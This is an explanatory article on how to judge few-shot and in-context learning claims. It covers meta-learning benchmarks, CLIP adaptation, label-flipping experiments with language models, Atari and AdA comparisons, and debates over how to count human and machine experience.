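| Untrained body with random weights, no head | Nothing | 32.9% | 43.2% |

NIL classifies a query image by comparing its features with those of the support images, much as a prototypical network does. It performed as well as full MAML without adjusting any weights. Raghu and colleagues also compared each layer's responses before and after adaptation, on a scale where 1 means identical. The body layers scored above 0.9 and the head below 0.5. They concluded that MAML succeeded on these benchmarks mainly through feature reuse rather than rapid learning.

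The features were still useful for classes the network had never seen, which is a real form of generalization. But the network had done nearly all of its learning before the test began. In the last row of the table, random features beat the 20% chance level by 13 percentage points with one example, so some of a score can come from simple visual similarity.

### Simple baselines

If few-shot accuracy depends mostly on good features, ordinary training might produce them just as well as meta-learning. In *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested a baseline that trained a network to classify all the training classes at once, froze it, and fitted a new final layer to the support examples of each test episode. This baseline had looked weak in earlier comparisons, partly because researchers had trained it without data augmentation, which adds cropped, flipped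 and recoloured copies of images. Augmentation raised the baseline's 5-shot accuracy on mini-ImageNet from 54.5% to 62.5%, about level with MAML's 62.7% in the same experiments. A variant that compared the angles between embeddings reached 66.4%, ahead of prototypical networks at 64.2%.

*Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reported better results from a similar method with a larger network. A frozen network with a simple linear classifier on top scored 62.0% with one example and 79.6% with five, about the same as the strongest meta-learning method with the same type of network (62.6% and 78.6%). Tian and colleagues then trained a second copy of their network to imitate the first as well as to predict the correct labels, which raised the scores to 64.8% and 82.1%. They also found that features learned without labels worked about as well as features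 learned from labelled images.

However, training on episodes can produce better features in some set-ups. When Raghu and colleagues trained their small network by ordinary classification and then used it without a head, it scored 39.7% with one example, against 48.4% after MAML training. Chen and colleagues found that differences between methods often shrank as networks got deeper, which may explain much of the disagreement.

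### Tests on other kinds of image

Chen and colleagues also trained models on mini-ImageNet's general photographs and tested them on 5-way 5-shot episodes made up entirely of bird species. According to *Regression Networks for Meta-Learning Few-Shot Classification* (2019), mini-ImageNet's usual 64 training classes include only three types of bird, none of which appear in the bird collection. The plain baseline scored highest at 65.6%, followed by prototypical networks at 62.0%, and MAML scored lowest at 51.3%. Giving MAML more adjustment steps during the test improved its results considerably, which suggests that the reused features were less adequate for the new images. *Meta-ticket* (2022) draws a similar conclusion from BOIL, a variant of MAML that adapts the body of the network. BOIL outperformed both MAML and ANIL when the test images came from a different dataset.

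Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Dataset*, made the test broader by combining ten image collections, including photographs, sketches, written characters and aircraft. They varied the number of classes and examples between episodes, and kept two collections, traffic signs and the everyday scenes of MSCOCO, entirely out of training. They trained each method once on ImageNet photographs alone and once on the training classes of all eight remaining collections. The results for prototypical networks were:

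| Test images | Trained on ImageNet only | Trained on eight collections |
|---|---|---|
| Omniglot characters | 60.0% | 79.6% |
| Aircraft | 53.1% | 71.1% |
| Quick Draw sketches | 49.0% | 64.9% |
| Traffic signs (never in training) | 47.1% | 46.5% |
| MSCOCO objects (never in training) | 41.0% | 39.9% |

Training on more kinds of image produced large gains on characters, aircraft and sketches, which were now in the training data, but none on traffic signs or MSCOCO, the two collections still left out. Among other methods, three of the seven improved on traffic signs, by 4 to 8 percentage points, but none improved noticeably on MSCOCO. Eight training collections may be too few for a network to learn how to handle an unfamiliar kind of image.

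On Meta-Dataset's traffic sign task, a network trained conventionally on ImageNet and then fine-tuned reached 66.8% accuracy, compared with 50.9% for the best meta-learning method. Part of that lead may come from the number of examples, because a Meta-Dataset episode could have up to 500 support images, and extra images helped fine-tuning more than they helped prototypical networks.

*A Broader Study of Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (Guo, Codella and colleagues, 2020) tested few-shot methods on images further from ordinary photographs, including diseased crops, satellite images, skin lesions and chest X-rays. Meta-learning sometimes did worse than a network with random weights. Accuracy tended to fall as the images became less like natural photographs. *Florence* (2021) reports the same pattern for a large pretrained vision model on this benchmark. With five classes and five examples of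 each, chance accuracy is 20%, and the model scored 97.7% on crop diseases, 90.0% on satellite images, 57.1% on skin lesions and 29.3% on chest X-rays.

These figures do not separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty. *Interpretable Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning with Rectified Target-Domain Local Alignment* (2026) points out that chest X-rays lack colour and perspective, but the signs of disease in them may also be hard for any learner to see. Even with 50 examples per class, Florence reached only 42.8%. The bird and traffic-sign results are better evidence about unfamiliarity because the ranking of methods changed along with the scores, so a method's lead on familiar images did not predict its lead on unfamiliar ones.

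The standard design could not have revealed this, because its training and test tasks come from one distribution. A high score shows that the system has learned that distribution, but it is weak evidence of breadth, since the test uses new classes in the same kind of task. The design also counts only the examples given at the test and leaves out earlier training. Before a 1-shot test, the meta-learning networks in Chen and colleagues' experiments went through up to 60,000 training episodes of 85 images each, or about 5 million viewings of images from the same 38,400 photographs.

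### Few-shot tests of pretrained vision models

Researchers now usually start from a model pretrained on millions of images, often OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and text. *Preserve and Sculpt* (2025) explains how such a model can classify images without any examples. One network embeds the image, and another embeds a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a frog". The model chooses the class whose phrase embedding is closest to the image embedding, so the phrase embedding serves as the class's prototype.

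*Feature Projection Learning for Better Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026) lists the 11 image collections that researchers now usually test on. They cover general objects, pets, cars, flowers, food, aircraft, textures, satellite images, scenes and human actions. Some researchers also adapt a model with 16 examples per ImageNet class and test it on altered versions of ImageNet, such as sketches. The simple recipe from 2019 and 2020 is still in use. For example, *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) keeps the pretrained networks frozen and trains only simple classifiers on their output.

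Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, found serious problems with how researchers run these tests. Many papers average results over only about three samples of support examples. With one satellite image per class, a single model's accuracy could range from below 50% to above 80% depending on which images the tester drew. Researchers also often choose training settings using a large labelled validation set, which someone with only a few examples would not have. The size of this second problem depends on the method. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* uses just two settings for all datasets, and varying the number of validation images changed its averages by at most 0.3 percentage points.

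Luo and colleagues built a replacement benchmark, FewTrans, with 600 sampled tasks from each of ten datasets. It combines predictions from a range of training settings, so nobody has to pick the best one. The researchers left out datasets of pets and food and one of general objects because current models had nearly solved them, and cars because many of the labels were wrong.

On FewTrans, pretraining affected accuracy much more than the adaptation method did. Five modern models pretrained on about a million ImageNet images averaged between 77.4% and 78.0%, while a model pretrained on 142 million images averaged 85.3%. Eight ways of adapting CLIP's image network scored between 81.0% and 82.3%. The only clearly worse method was training a linear classifier on the frozen network, which scored 77.2%.

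The results for CLIP also show how much the examples themselves contributed. The right-hand column gives its accuracy after fine-tuning on at most ten examples per class:

| Test images | No examples | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-100) | 92.9% | 94.9% |
| Flowers | 86.3% | 96.9% |
| Satellite images | 64.4% | 88.5% |
| Fungi | 38.7% | 54.8% |

On everyday objects, CLIP could do almost the whole task without examples, so its final score is poor evidence of fast learning. The gain of 24 points on satellite images is better evidence. Fungi remained difficult, which Luo and colleagues attribute to species names that are rare in ordinary text. Accuracy without examples also doesn't reliably predict how well a model will learn from them. *Few-Shot Adaptation Benchmark for Remote Sensing Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared two satellite-image models that were about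 equally accurate without examples, and one did better after both were given a few.

Newer models that combine vision with a full language model are rarely given such tests. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that developers mostly evaluate them by asking questions about images and neglect fine distinctions, such as those between species.

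FewTrans includes one direct test of whether learning a few classes helps with others. Luo and colleagues adapted CLIP to some of the classes in each dataset and then tested it on other classes from the same dataset. Every method designed specifically for adapting CLIP improved CLIP's average accuracy on the classes it had examples of, but made it less accurate on the other classes than it was without adaptation.

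## Learning from examples in the prompt: is it learning, or recognition of a known task?

Researchers traced most of the image classifiers' few-shot accuracy to features the networks had before the test. Nobody can list all the tasks in a large language model's pretraining text, so researchers have altered the examples in the prompt or trained small models on tasks they could count.

### How a few-shot prompt works

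A few-shot prompt ends with an unanswered input, like the "cheese =>" in GPT-3's translation prompt. The model continues the text, as it did in pretraining, and the tester takes the continuation as the answer. The model's weights don't change, so whatever it gets from the examples lasts only as long as the prompt.

GPT-3 made this method famous in 2020. Brown and colleagues noted that people can usually do a new language task after a short instruction or a couple of demonstrations, and they wanted AI systems to have the same "fluidity and generality". GPT-3's results suggested that larger models would get closer to this, because few-shot scores across the 42 benchmarks rose faster with model size than zero-shot scores did. Larger models seemed to learn better from examples as well as store more knowledge.

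The strongest evidence of learning came from word puzzles that Brown and colleagues invented for the purpose:

| Puzzle | No examples | One example | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove symbols inserted between letters | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Restore rotated letters ("lyinevitab" to "inevitably") | 3.7% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| Solve an anagram with the first two and last two letters in place | 8.9% | 25.9% | 39.7% |
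| Reverse a word spelled backwards | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Examples raised scores on the first three puzzles by far more than the seven percentage points they added on TriviaQA. Brown and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 appeared to learn these tasks during the test, since it could rarely do them without examples and the tasks were unlikely to occur in its training text. But a model can also fail without examples because the instruction alone does not make the task clear. One example raised the score on the first puzzle from 8% to 45%, perhaps mostly by showing what the tester wanted.

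Brown and colleagues described a spectrum from recognizing a task seen in training to learning a skill from scratch. They thought GPT-3's position on it might vary by task, with translation closer to recognition and word puzzles closer to learning from scratch.

### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a prompt contains film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative". If the model is recognizing a known task, it learned to judge sentiment in pretraining, and the examples only indicate that it should do so now. If it is learning the task, it infers from the examples which kind of review gets which label.

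If the model is recognizing a known task, wrong labels should do little harm as long as the prompt still looks like a sentiment task. Extra examples should stop helping once the task is clear, and meaningless labels should ruin the model's performance. If the model is instead learning from the pairs, wrong labels should mislead it, extra examples should keep helping, and meaningless labels should work nearly as well as ordinary ones.

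In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) gave a mathematical argument for recognition. They assumed that pretraining text is a mixture of many hidden tasks, and proved that a model can then pick up one of those tasks efficiently from a prompt. In this setting, the examples serve more to identify the task than to teach it. The theorem covers only tasks in the mixture, so it does not show what happens with a new task outside it.

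### Random and reversed labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested the prediction about wrong labels. They gave six language models prompts with 16 examples and replaced the correct labels with random ones. They used 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, but tested the two largest models, including GPT-3, on only six. Scores fell by just 2.6 percentage points on average for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice.

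Random labels are sometimes right by chance, so Min and colleagues also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, kept 97% of the benefit of having examples. On classification it lost nearly 10 points, but still did better than with no examples. Using more than eight examples made little difference to the models' scores.

Other changes to the prompt lowered scores more. Scores fell by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups when the inputs were replaced with unrelated sentences, and by 5 to 16 points under the usual way of scoring answers when the labels were random English words. The examples therefore helped mainly by showing what the inputs looked like, what answers were possible and how to lay them out, much as we would expect if the models were recognizing a known task. However, some of the models barely beat guessing on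 many datasets even with correct labels, so wrong labels could not have reduced their scores much.

Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) got a different result with larger models in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*. They reversed all the labels in the prompt, so that good reviews were labeled "negative", but still scored the models' answers against the true labels. A model that ignores the reversal keeps its score, while one that follows it falls below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, and following the reversal perfectly would have brought it to about 10%. Small models hardly changed their answers, and GPT-3 fell only to about the level of guessing.

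Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", and small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the accuracy of Google's PaLM was close to chance with 8 billion or 62 billion weights, but well above it with 540 billion.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2024) wrote in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* that there was still no consensus on how in-context learning works. Their experiments gave evidence against the view that models only recognize known tasks. When models did better than guessing with normal labels, reversing the labels usually made them significantly worse. The small effect that Min and colleagues found seems to have been largely due to the models they tested, rather than to in-context learning in general.

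A model that resists reversed labels may still be able to learn. Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM fine-tuned to follow instructions, was better than PaLM at learning the labels "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 percentage points at the smallest size. But with reversed labels, its accuracy never fell below chance, whereas PaLM's fell as low as 31%. The reversal test measures both whether a model can learn from the examples and whether it follows them over the normal meanings of the words. If a user had mislabelled the examples by accident, Flan-PaLM's behaviour would be better.

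### Measuring recognition and learning separately

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, measured recognition and learning in the same models. They compared normal prompts with two altered versions. One had random labels, so the model could only recognize the task. The other replaced the labels with numbers or other symbols and removed any wording that gave the task away, so the model had to learn which symbol stood for which label. They changed the pairing with every prompt because language models tend to associate even "0" with "negative".

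Across 16 classification datasets, performance with random labels stayed roughly flat as models grew or received more examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model tested, with 350 million weights, beat guessing by about 10 percentage points with random labels. With symbols as labels, small models did poorly, but large ones improved as the number of examples rose to 32. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model did about as well with symbols as with normal labels. So GPT-3 could learn new labels in this test, although it could not follow reversed ones in the experiments by Wei and colleagues.

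In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) later tracked both abilities during pretraining. They found that the two abilities compete, and that models with stronger competition were worse at in-context learning.

The symbol test shows real learning, but possibly not much. A model that learned to tell good reviews from bad ones in pretraining only has to find out which group is "0" and which is "1", and a single example can settle that. Performance with symbols also improved more slowly when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which is a harder distinction. Pan and colleagues acknowledged that what they called learning might be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model matches patterns in the prompt to concepts it already has.

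### How many training tasks are enough?

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, avoided the problem of unknown training data by using only artificial tasks. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, w, that related inputs to outputs:

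y = w · x + noise

Here x is another list of eight numbers, and w · x means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Each prompt contained up to 16 pairs of x and y for one task, and the model had to predict y for the next x. The researchers controlled how many different lists w they used in pretraining, then tested the model on new ones.

They compared the transformer with two statistical methods. One is a pure recognizer that considers only the pretraining tasks. It gives each known w a weight proportional to

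exp(−Σ(y − w · x)² / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise, and predicts with the weighted average of the known lists. The other method, ridge regression, calculates w directly from the examples and can arrive at any value:

w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

X and y contain all the inputs and outputs in the prompt, and I is the identity matrix.

A version with one number instead of eight shows the difference. Suppose the pretraining tasks were w = 1 and w = 3, the new task is w = 2.5, and the examples are (1, 2.5) and (2, 5). With σ² = 0.25, the recognizer puts almost all its weight on 3, the nearest pretraining task. Ridge regression gives 12.5 / 5.25, or about 2.38. More examples would bring that estimate closer to 2.5, but the recognizer would stay at 3.

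With up to about 64 pretraining tasks, the transformer behaved like the recognizer and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it began to do better than the recognizer. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, further training on the same tasks made the model more like the recognizer, while above it, further training made the model more like ridge regression. A transformer trained on a limited set of tasks can therefore solve tasks outside that set almost as well as possible.

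The threshold does not carry over to language models. It rose when Raventós and colleagues gave the tasks more dimensions or made the network larger, and it fell when they used a training penalty that keeps weights small. The new tasks were also only partly new, since each was another list of eight numbers from the same distribution, used in the same equation. Like the new classes in mini-ImageNet episodes, they test generalization within one family. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) links this limit to the no-free-lunch theorem, stating that in-context learning cannot work on test tasks totally unrelated to the pretraining tasks.

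Researchers also disagree about what the transformer learns. *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* rejects the idea that the transformer learns a standard regression algorithm. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) studied the same problem with kernel machines, simpler learners that do not develop their own features. These learned a general solution first, then gradually memorized the training tasks as training continued. Turnbull and Simon suggest that the general solution may be an unfinished version of the memorized one. If so, success on new regression tasks is not evidence of a sophisticated learning ability.

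### Prompts that testers chose with extra data

Few-shot scores also depend on how testers write the prompt, and even a single comma can matter. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) pointed out in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* that researchers often tried several prompts and kept the one that did best on a large set of additional labelled examples. Brown and colleagues had done this with GPT-3. The choice of prompt therefore depended on many more examples than the few the model saw in it. Perez and colleagues called this tuned few-shot learning. In true few-shot learning, the tester must choose the prompt using only the few examples available.

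They measured the difference on questions about facts, such as where Dante was born, with five examples for each type of question and about a dozen candidate prompts. One of their selection methods put four examples in the prompt, tested the model on the fifth, and repeated this until each example had served as the test. Across nine models, prompts chosen by this method or a similar one scored 5 to 7 percentage points below the best prompt and closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. For the largest GPT-3 model, the first method found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice.

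Much of this gap comes from the tester's difficulty in finding a good prompt, not from a limit in the model, which reached the higher score with the same five examples when given the best prompt. But someone with only five examples would usually not find that prompt, so the published score overstates how well learning from five examples works. Perez and colleagues argued that researchers should compare tuned few-shot results with those of ordinary training on all the labelled data, including the examples used to choose the prompt.

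### Datasets that came out before the training data

Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training text for copies of test questions. Training text can also contain other solved examples of the same task, such as the training portion of a public dataset, and the model's result is then not truly few-shot. In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2023) looked for this problem by comparing datasets released before and after each model's training data was collected. They tested 12 models, from GPT-3 to LLaMA, on 16 classification datasets. In 136 of the model-dataset pairs, the dataset was released before the training data was collected, and in 56 it was released afterward.

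The models were far more likely to do better than always guessing the most common label on older datasets than on newer ones. The newer datasets do not seem to have been harder, since an ordinary fine-tuned model's accuracy was unrelated to the datasets' release dates. Between two early versions of GPT-3, performance improved on datasets from before 2021 but declined on later ones.

Li and Flanigan also prompted the models to write training examples for each task, and later GPT-3 versions could do this for most of the older datasets. After removing newer datasets for which a model could produce such examples, they had 51 pairings of a model and a dataset with no sign of contamination. The model beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin in only one.

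That last figure may understate the models' ability. Four early models, trained on data from 2020 or earlier, account for 28 of the 51 pairings, and they may have failed because they were weak at classification, with or without contamination. The comparison of older and newer datasets is stronger evidence. It fits the recognition account, since examples in a prompt can easily point to a task the model has already been trained on.

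### A large test with formal tasks

de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, returned to the question with tasks defined by formal rules. The experiments in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* covered four language models and nine families of tasks, with up to 100 examples per prompt and 1.89 million predictions from each model. De Wynter argues that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning, and accuracy did rise with the number of examples. This differs from the result of Min and colleagues, whose models gained little after eight.

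However, the models were sensitive to changes in the distribution of the data, especially when the prompt had them write out their reasoning. Their accuracy also varied widely between formally similar tasks. De Wynter concluded that in-context learning has limited ability to generalize to unseen tasks. The uneven results make it harder to believe that these models had one general procedure for learning from examples, because such a procedure should have handled similar tasks about equally well.

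### Learning an unfamiliar language

Translating a language that is almost absent from the web is a more natural test. Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues used Kalamang in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language*. They gave models a word list, example sentences and parts of a grammar book, then had them translate between Kalamang and English. According to *Cartridges* (2025), the materials include 375 sentence pairs and a grammar extract of about 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Anthropic's Claude 2 did best with all three kinds of material, but a person who learned from the same kind of material did considerably better.

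The models learned vocabulary and sentence patterns from the book's translated examples and made little use of its explanations, although their success had seemed to show that they could learn a language from its written rules. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) separated the explanations from the examples. Adding the explanations to the examples raised scores by 0.7 points on a 100-point scale for translation into Kalamang and lowered them by 0.3 for translation into English. Removing the examples lowered scores by up to 8 points. The test sets contained only 50 short sentences, so they could easily have missed a small benefit from the explanations.

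More recent models do much better on some tests of this kind. Li and Sproat (2026), in *Last Words*, invented six systems of number names so that no model would have seen them. In one, 2022 is "kei kero keifti sei", or "two thousand twenty two". Another puts the units before the tens, as German does, giving "kei kero sei pa keifti". For each system, the researchers gave two Claude models about 50 numbers with their names and had them name 500 others, up to 999,999. The models did this once by reasoning alone and once by writing a program.

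Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, did poorly. When it wrote programs, it got almost no names completely right. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, made no mistakes in four of the six systems. In the other two, its apparent errors came from a fault in Li and Sproat's rules. They had meant to give the number one a special position before words like "thousand", but their program gave that position to every number beginning with the digit 1, such as 163. They had also left out the examples that might have revealed this. Opus 4.8 applied the exception only to the number one, as a natural language would, and Li and Sproat counted its performance as perfect.

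This is much stronger evidence of learning than the symbol labels, because the model had to combine unfamiliar words according to several rules at once. The disputed answers also show how much it relied on earlier knowledge, because where the examples left the rule open, it chose one like those of real languages. Li and Sproat had modelled their systems on real ones, and they assume that Claude's training text included explanations of how number names work, so the kinds of rule were probably familiar to the model even though the words were new. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) also uses invented languages, with rules such as having no pronouns, and attributes models' success to abstraction based on meaning.

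### New knowledge and old skills

Results like these are hard to classify as either recognition or learning. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (Tong, 2026) presents a theory in which examples retrieve tasks known from pretraining, and the model can also combine simple known tasks into more complex ones it has not seen. Naming 163,080 in an invented language could be an example, since it combines looking up words with ordering and joining them.

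*CL-bench* (2026) makes a related distinction between the new knowledge a task puts in the prompt, such as the laws of a fictional country or experimental data from which the model must find the governing law, and the reasoning skills the model already has. Since models solve some of these tasks, *CL-bench* credits them with a "nascent capacity" for learning from context. People also use skills they already have when they learn the rules of a new game by playing it, so relying on existing skills does not disqualify this as learning.

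To support a claim about breadth, a model that learns from a prompt should also be able to use what it learned on another task. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested this with sequences of random moves between connected states, which in some cases formed a line. Open-weight models formed internal representations of the arrangement, but these were "largely inert" when another task required them. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 models, all from 2025, did better, especially when the states formed a line.

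## Comparing learning speed with people, and how to count earlier experience

Claims that a model learns fast usually involve a comparison with people. Researchers make this comparison by drawing learning curves, which plot performance against experience. They can give a machine and a person the same amount of experience and compare their scores, or fix a score and compare how much experience each needs to reach it. Either way, they have to decide where each curve starts. An untrained neural network's curve starts with random weights, while a person's usually starts at the first contact with the task, after years of seeing, moving and talking.

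### Two hours of Atari

The Atari 100k test allows a system 100,000 actions in each of 26 Atari video games, or about two hours of play per game. The people who set the human scores also practised for about two hours. Researchers put the results on a common scale:

(system's score − random player's score) / (person's score − random player's score)

A system that does no better than random play gets 0%, and one that matches the person gets 100%.

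*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, which reached a median of 109.0% and a mean of 194.3%. EfficientZero learns a model that predicts the results of its actions, and uses it to search possible moves before acting. It also goes back over stored play with its latest model, so it learns more from each game. DeepMind's earlier system, DQN, had a median of 96% after about 925 hours of play per game. Some systems trained on 100 billion frames, which *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) converts to 52.7 years of continuous play.

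The averages hide large differences between games. EfficientZero beat the human score on 14 of the 26 games. It had a scaled score of about 1,430% in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, but only 0.1% in Private Eye, a detective game with few rewards. According to a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong about the gap in learning efficiency, the improved EfficientZero V2 beat people on 15 games but still failed at Private Eye.

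The two hours also leave out the play that EfficientZero imagines while searching. In a comment on the post, the researcher Steven Byrnes discusses a hypothetical AlphaZero that needs only 100 real games to learn the rules and plays the other 40 million "in its head". Byrnes would still consider the 40 million important for understanding the system. Counting real attempts is right for a robot that breaks when it falls, but imagined practice also matters when comparing how brains and machines learn.

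### What people bring to a new game

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much people's earlier knowledge helps them play video games. They built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids enemies and spikes, and takes a key to a door. Nobody told the players the goal. The researchers then changed how the game looked without changing its layout or rules, and gave each version to 120 new people.

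| Version of the game | Average time to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks in place of recognizable objects | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Background that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder different | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
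| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All of these cues removed | 20 minutes | 40 |

Many people gave up on the last version, so the researchers raised the pay to encourage them to finish. The 20-minute average may be too low, since struggling players were probably the most likely to quit. Players benefited less from knowing what a key or a spike is than from the more general assumptions that distinct objects are worth exploring and that similar things behave alike.

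The original game was too hard for learning programs, so Dubey and colleagues tested one on a smaller game. People finished it in about 3,000 actions, or 6,500 when the objects were disguised. The program, which got a reward for exploring, needed about 4 million actions in both versions, with no significant difference between them. This suggests that people slowed down because they could no longer use what they already knew, not because the new pictures were more complex.

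Even so, changing the game's appearance only cut people's advantage from about 1,300 times to about 600 times. The remaining advantage could come from a better way of learning, or from knowledge that people still had, such as how gravity and arrow keys work. When Dubey and colleagues made a version that reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they found it extremely hard themselves, despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times. No experiment can remove everything an adult knows, so this method cannot fully separate the two explanations.

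Researchers can also add knowledge to the machine. In *Language and Experience* (2025), people and programs had ten lives to learn each of ten new games. The median person solved nine games. A program that worked out which actions would teach it most about the rules solved all ten, while a standard deep-learning program could not finish a single level. A machine can therefore learn quickly, at least when its designers build in the right structure for such games.

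### AdA

DeepMind's AdA (Adaptive Agent) got its knowledge from training instead. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, trained it in XLand, a simulated 3D world where objects combine according to rules that are often hidden. Bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might turn them into a purple cube. The agent gets several trials at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets between trials and AdA's weights stay fixed throughout the test, but its memory carries over, so it can try a combination in the first trial and use what it found in the second.

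The researchers compared AdA with 100 people on 30 hand-designed tasks that it had not seen in training. AdA improved about as quickly as the people did, and sometimes more quickly in the first few trials. The people had first completed 23 practice tasks, and some had trouble with lag, which may have lowered their scores.

AdA trained for 100 billion steps on tasks drawn from a pool of 25 billion. It failed one test task that people could solve, which required using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand. AdA had learned to experiment quickly, but only with the kinds of problem in its training.

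### One learner, four results

AdA can look much faster or much slower than a person, depending on what we count. Suppose, using invented trial counts, that AdA masters a new task after three 40-second trials and a 20-year-old needs five. AdA makes 7.5 observations per second, so 100 billion steps amount to about 420 years of play. At 16 waking hours a day, the 20-year-old has been awake for about 13 years.

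| What we count | AdA | Person | Who learns faster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the new task | 2 minutes | 3 minutes 20 seconds | AdA, by 1.7 times |
| The task and AdA's training | 420 years | 3 minutes 20 seconds | The person, by 66 million times |
| The task and the person's earlier life | 2 minutes | 13 years | AdA, by 3.5 million times |
| The task and both histories | 420 years | 13 years | The person, by about 32 times |

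The second and third rows are unfair because they count only one learner's past, but many well-known comparisons resemble the second row. The LessWrong post estimates that DeepMind's AlphaStar played the strategy game StarCraft II against itself for the equivalent of 13,300 years, whereas a person can become competitive in less than a year. This comparison counts all of AlphaStar's experience but only the person's time with the game.

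The last row is fairer, but it treats all experience as equally relevant. AdA spent all of its 420 years in XLand, while the person spent most of their 13 years on other things, such as learning to speak, read and cook. Counting only relevant experience, as Chollet's formula does for priors, would increase the person's lead. Counting evolution as experience would reduce it, but nobody knows how to convert evolution into years of practice.

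Where to start counting experience depends on the question. The first row can be used to estimate how soon a trained system will master a similar task, but judging whether its training method is as efficient as human learning requires counting the earlier experience of both the system and the people.

### Does childhood close the gap?

The same dispute arises over language. According to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), a 13-year-old may have heard about 100 million words, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 150,000 times as much. *AI Learning Efficiency*, a page on the Wellesley College computer science department's website, concludes that large language models are not on the way to general intelligence, because the capacity to learn is an important part of intelligence and these models are bad at it.

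The LessWrong post replies that people have far more experience than their word counts suggest. In its view, a teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours is being "fine-tuned on driving after a roughly two decade-long pretraining run". The post estimates what a child has seen by age 12:

1 million nerve fibres × 10 bits per second × 1.2 for the second eye × 200 million waking seconds = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits

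A text collection of 40 trillion tokens contains about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits if each token carries 4 bits of information. By this estimate, the child has received about 15 times as much data as the model. The ratio falls to 4 if we count the text at its ordinary storage size, and would fall further if we removed the repetition in what a child sees from one minute to the next.

Byrnes replies that people who are born blind, or who are deafblind, are as intelligent as anyone else, although they miss nearly all of this data. This is a strong objection to explanations based on the volume of visual data. Touch, movement and conversation may still matter more than their share of the data suggests, particularly because children can choose what to explore and get feedback on their mistakes.

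Researchers have also tried giving models a child's amount of language. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes the BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023 and has a track that limits training to 100 million words. The challenge aims partly to find out what makes children such efficient learners. In *Baby Scale* (2026), Feng, Tan and Frank used much less text, training models on transcripts of what children in 20 families heard and said at home. Trained on all 2.8 million tokens, a small GPT-2 model chose the grammatical sentence in a pair 67% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. It scored 50% on basic knowledge of the world.

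This fits the view that children learn about the world largely from things other than words. But the transcripts also contained far fewer words than the 10 to 100 million that children hear in early development, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of missing sights and sounds from the effect of having too little language.

### Evolution and the driving test

Evolution may have given people a head start, but it cannot have stored much knowledge in their genes. *AI Learning Efficiency* puts the human genome at about 700 megabytes, much less than the roughly 12 gigabytes needed for a small version of Llama. The genome could still specify a good learning procedure, or drives such as curiosity. If it does, people learn efficiently because evolution gave them something that current systems may lack, which is close to the critics' argument.

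Byrnes accepts that it is unfair to compare a person's 30 hours of driving lessons with a self-driving company's entire training data. But Byrnes argues that no known general learning algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, videos and books, then learn to drive from 30 hours of practice. This is a better test than the first comparison because it lets the machine have years of earlier experience, as a person does.

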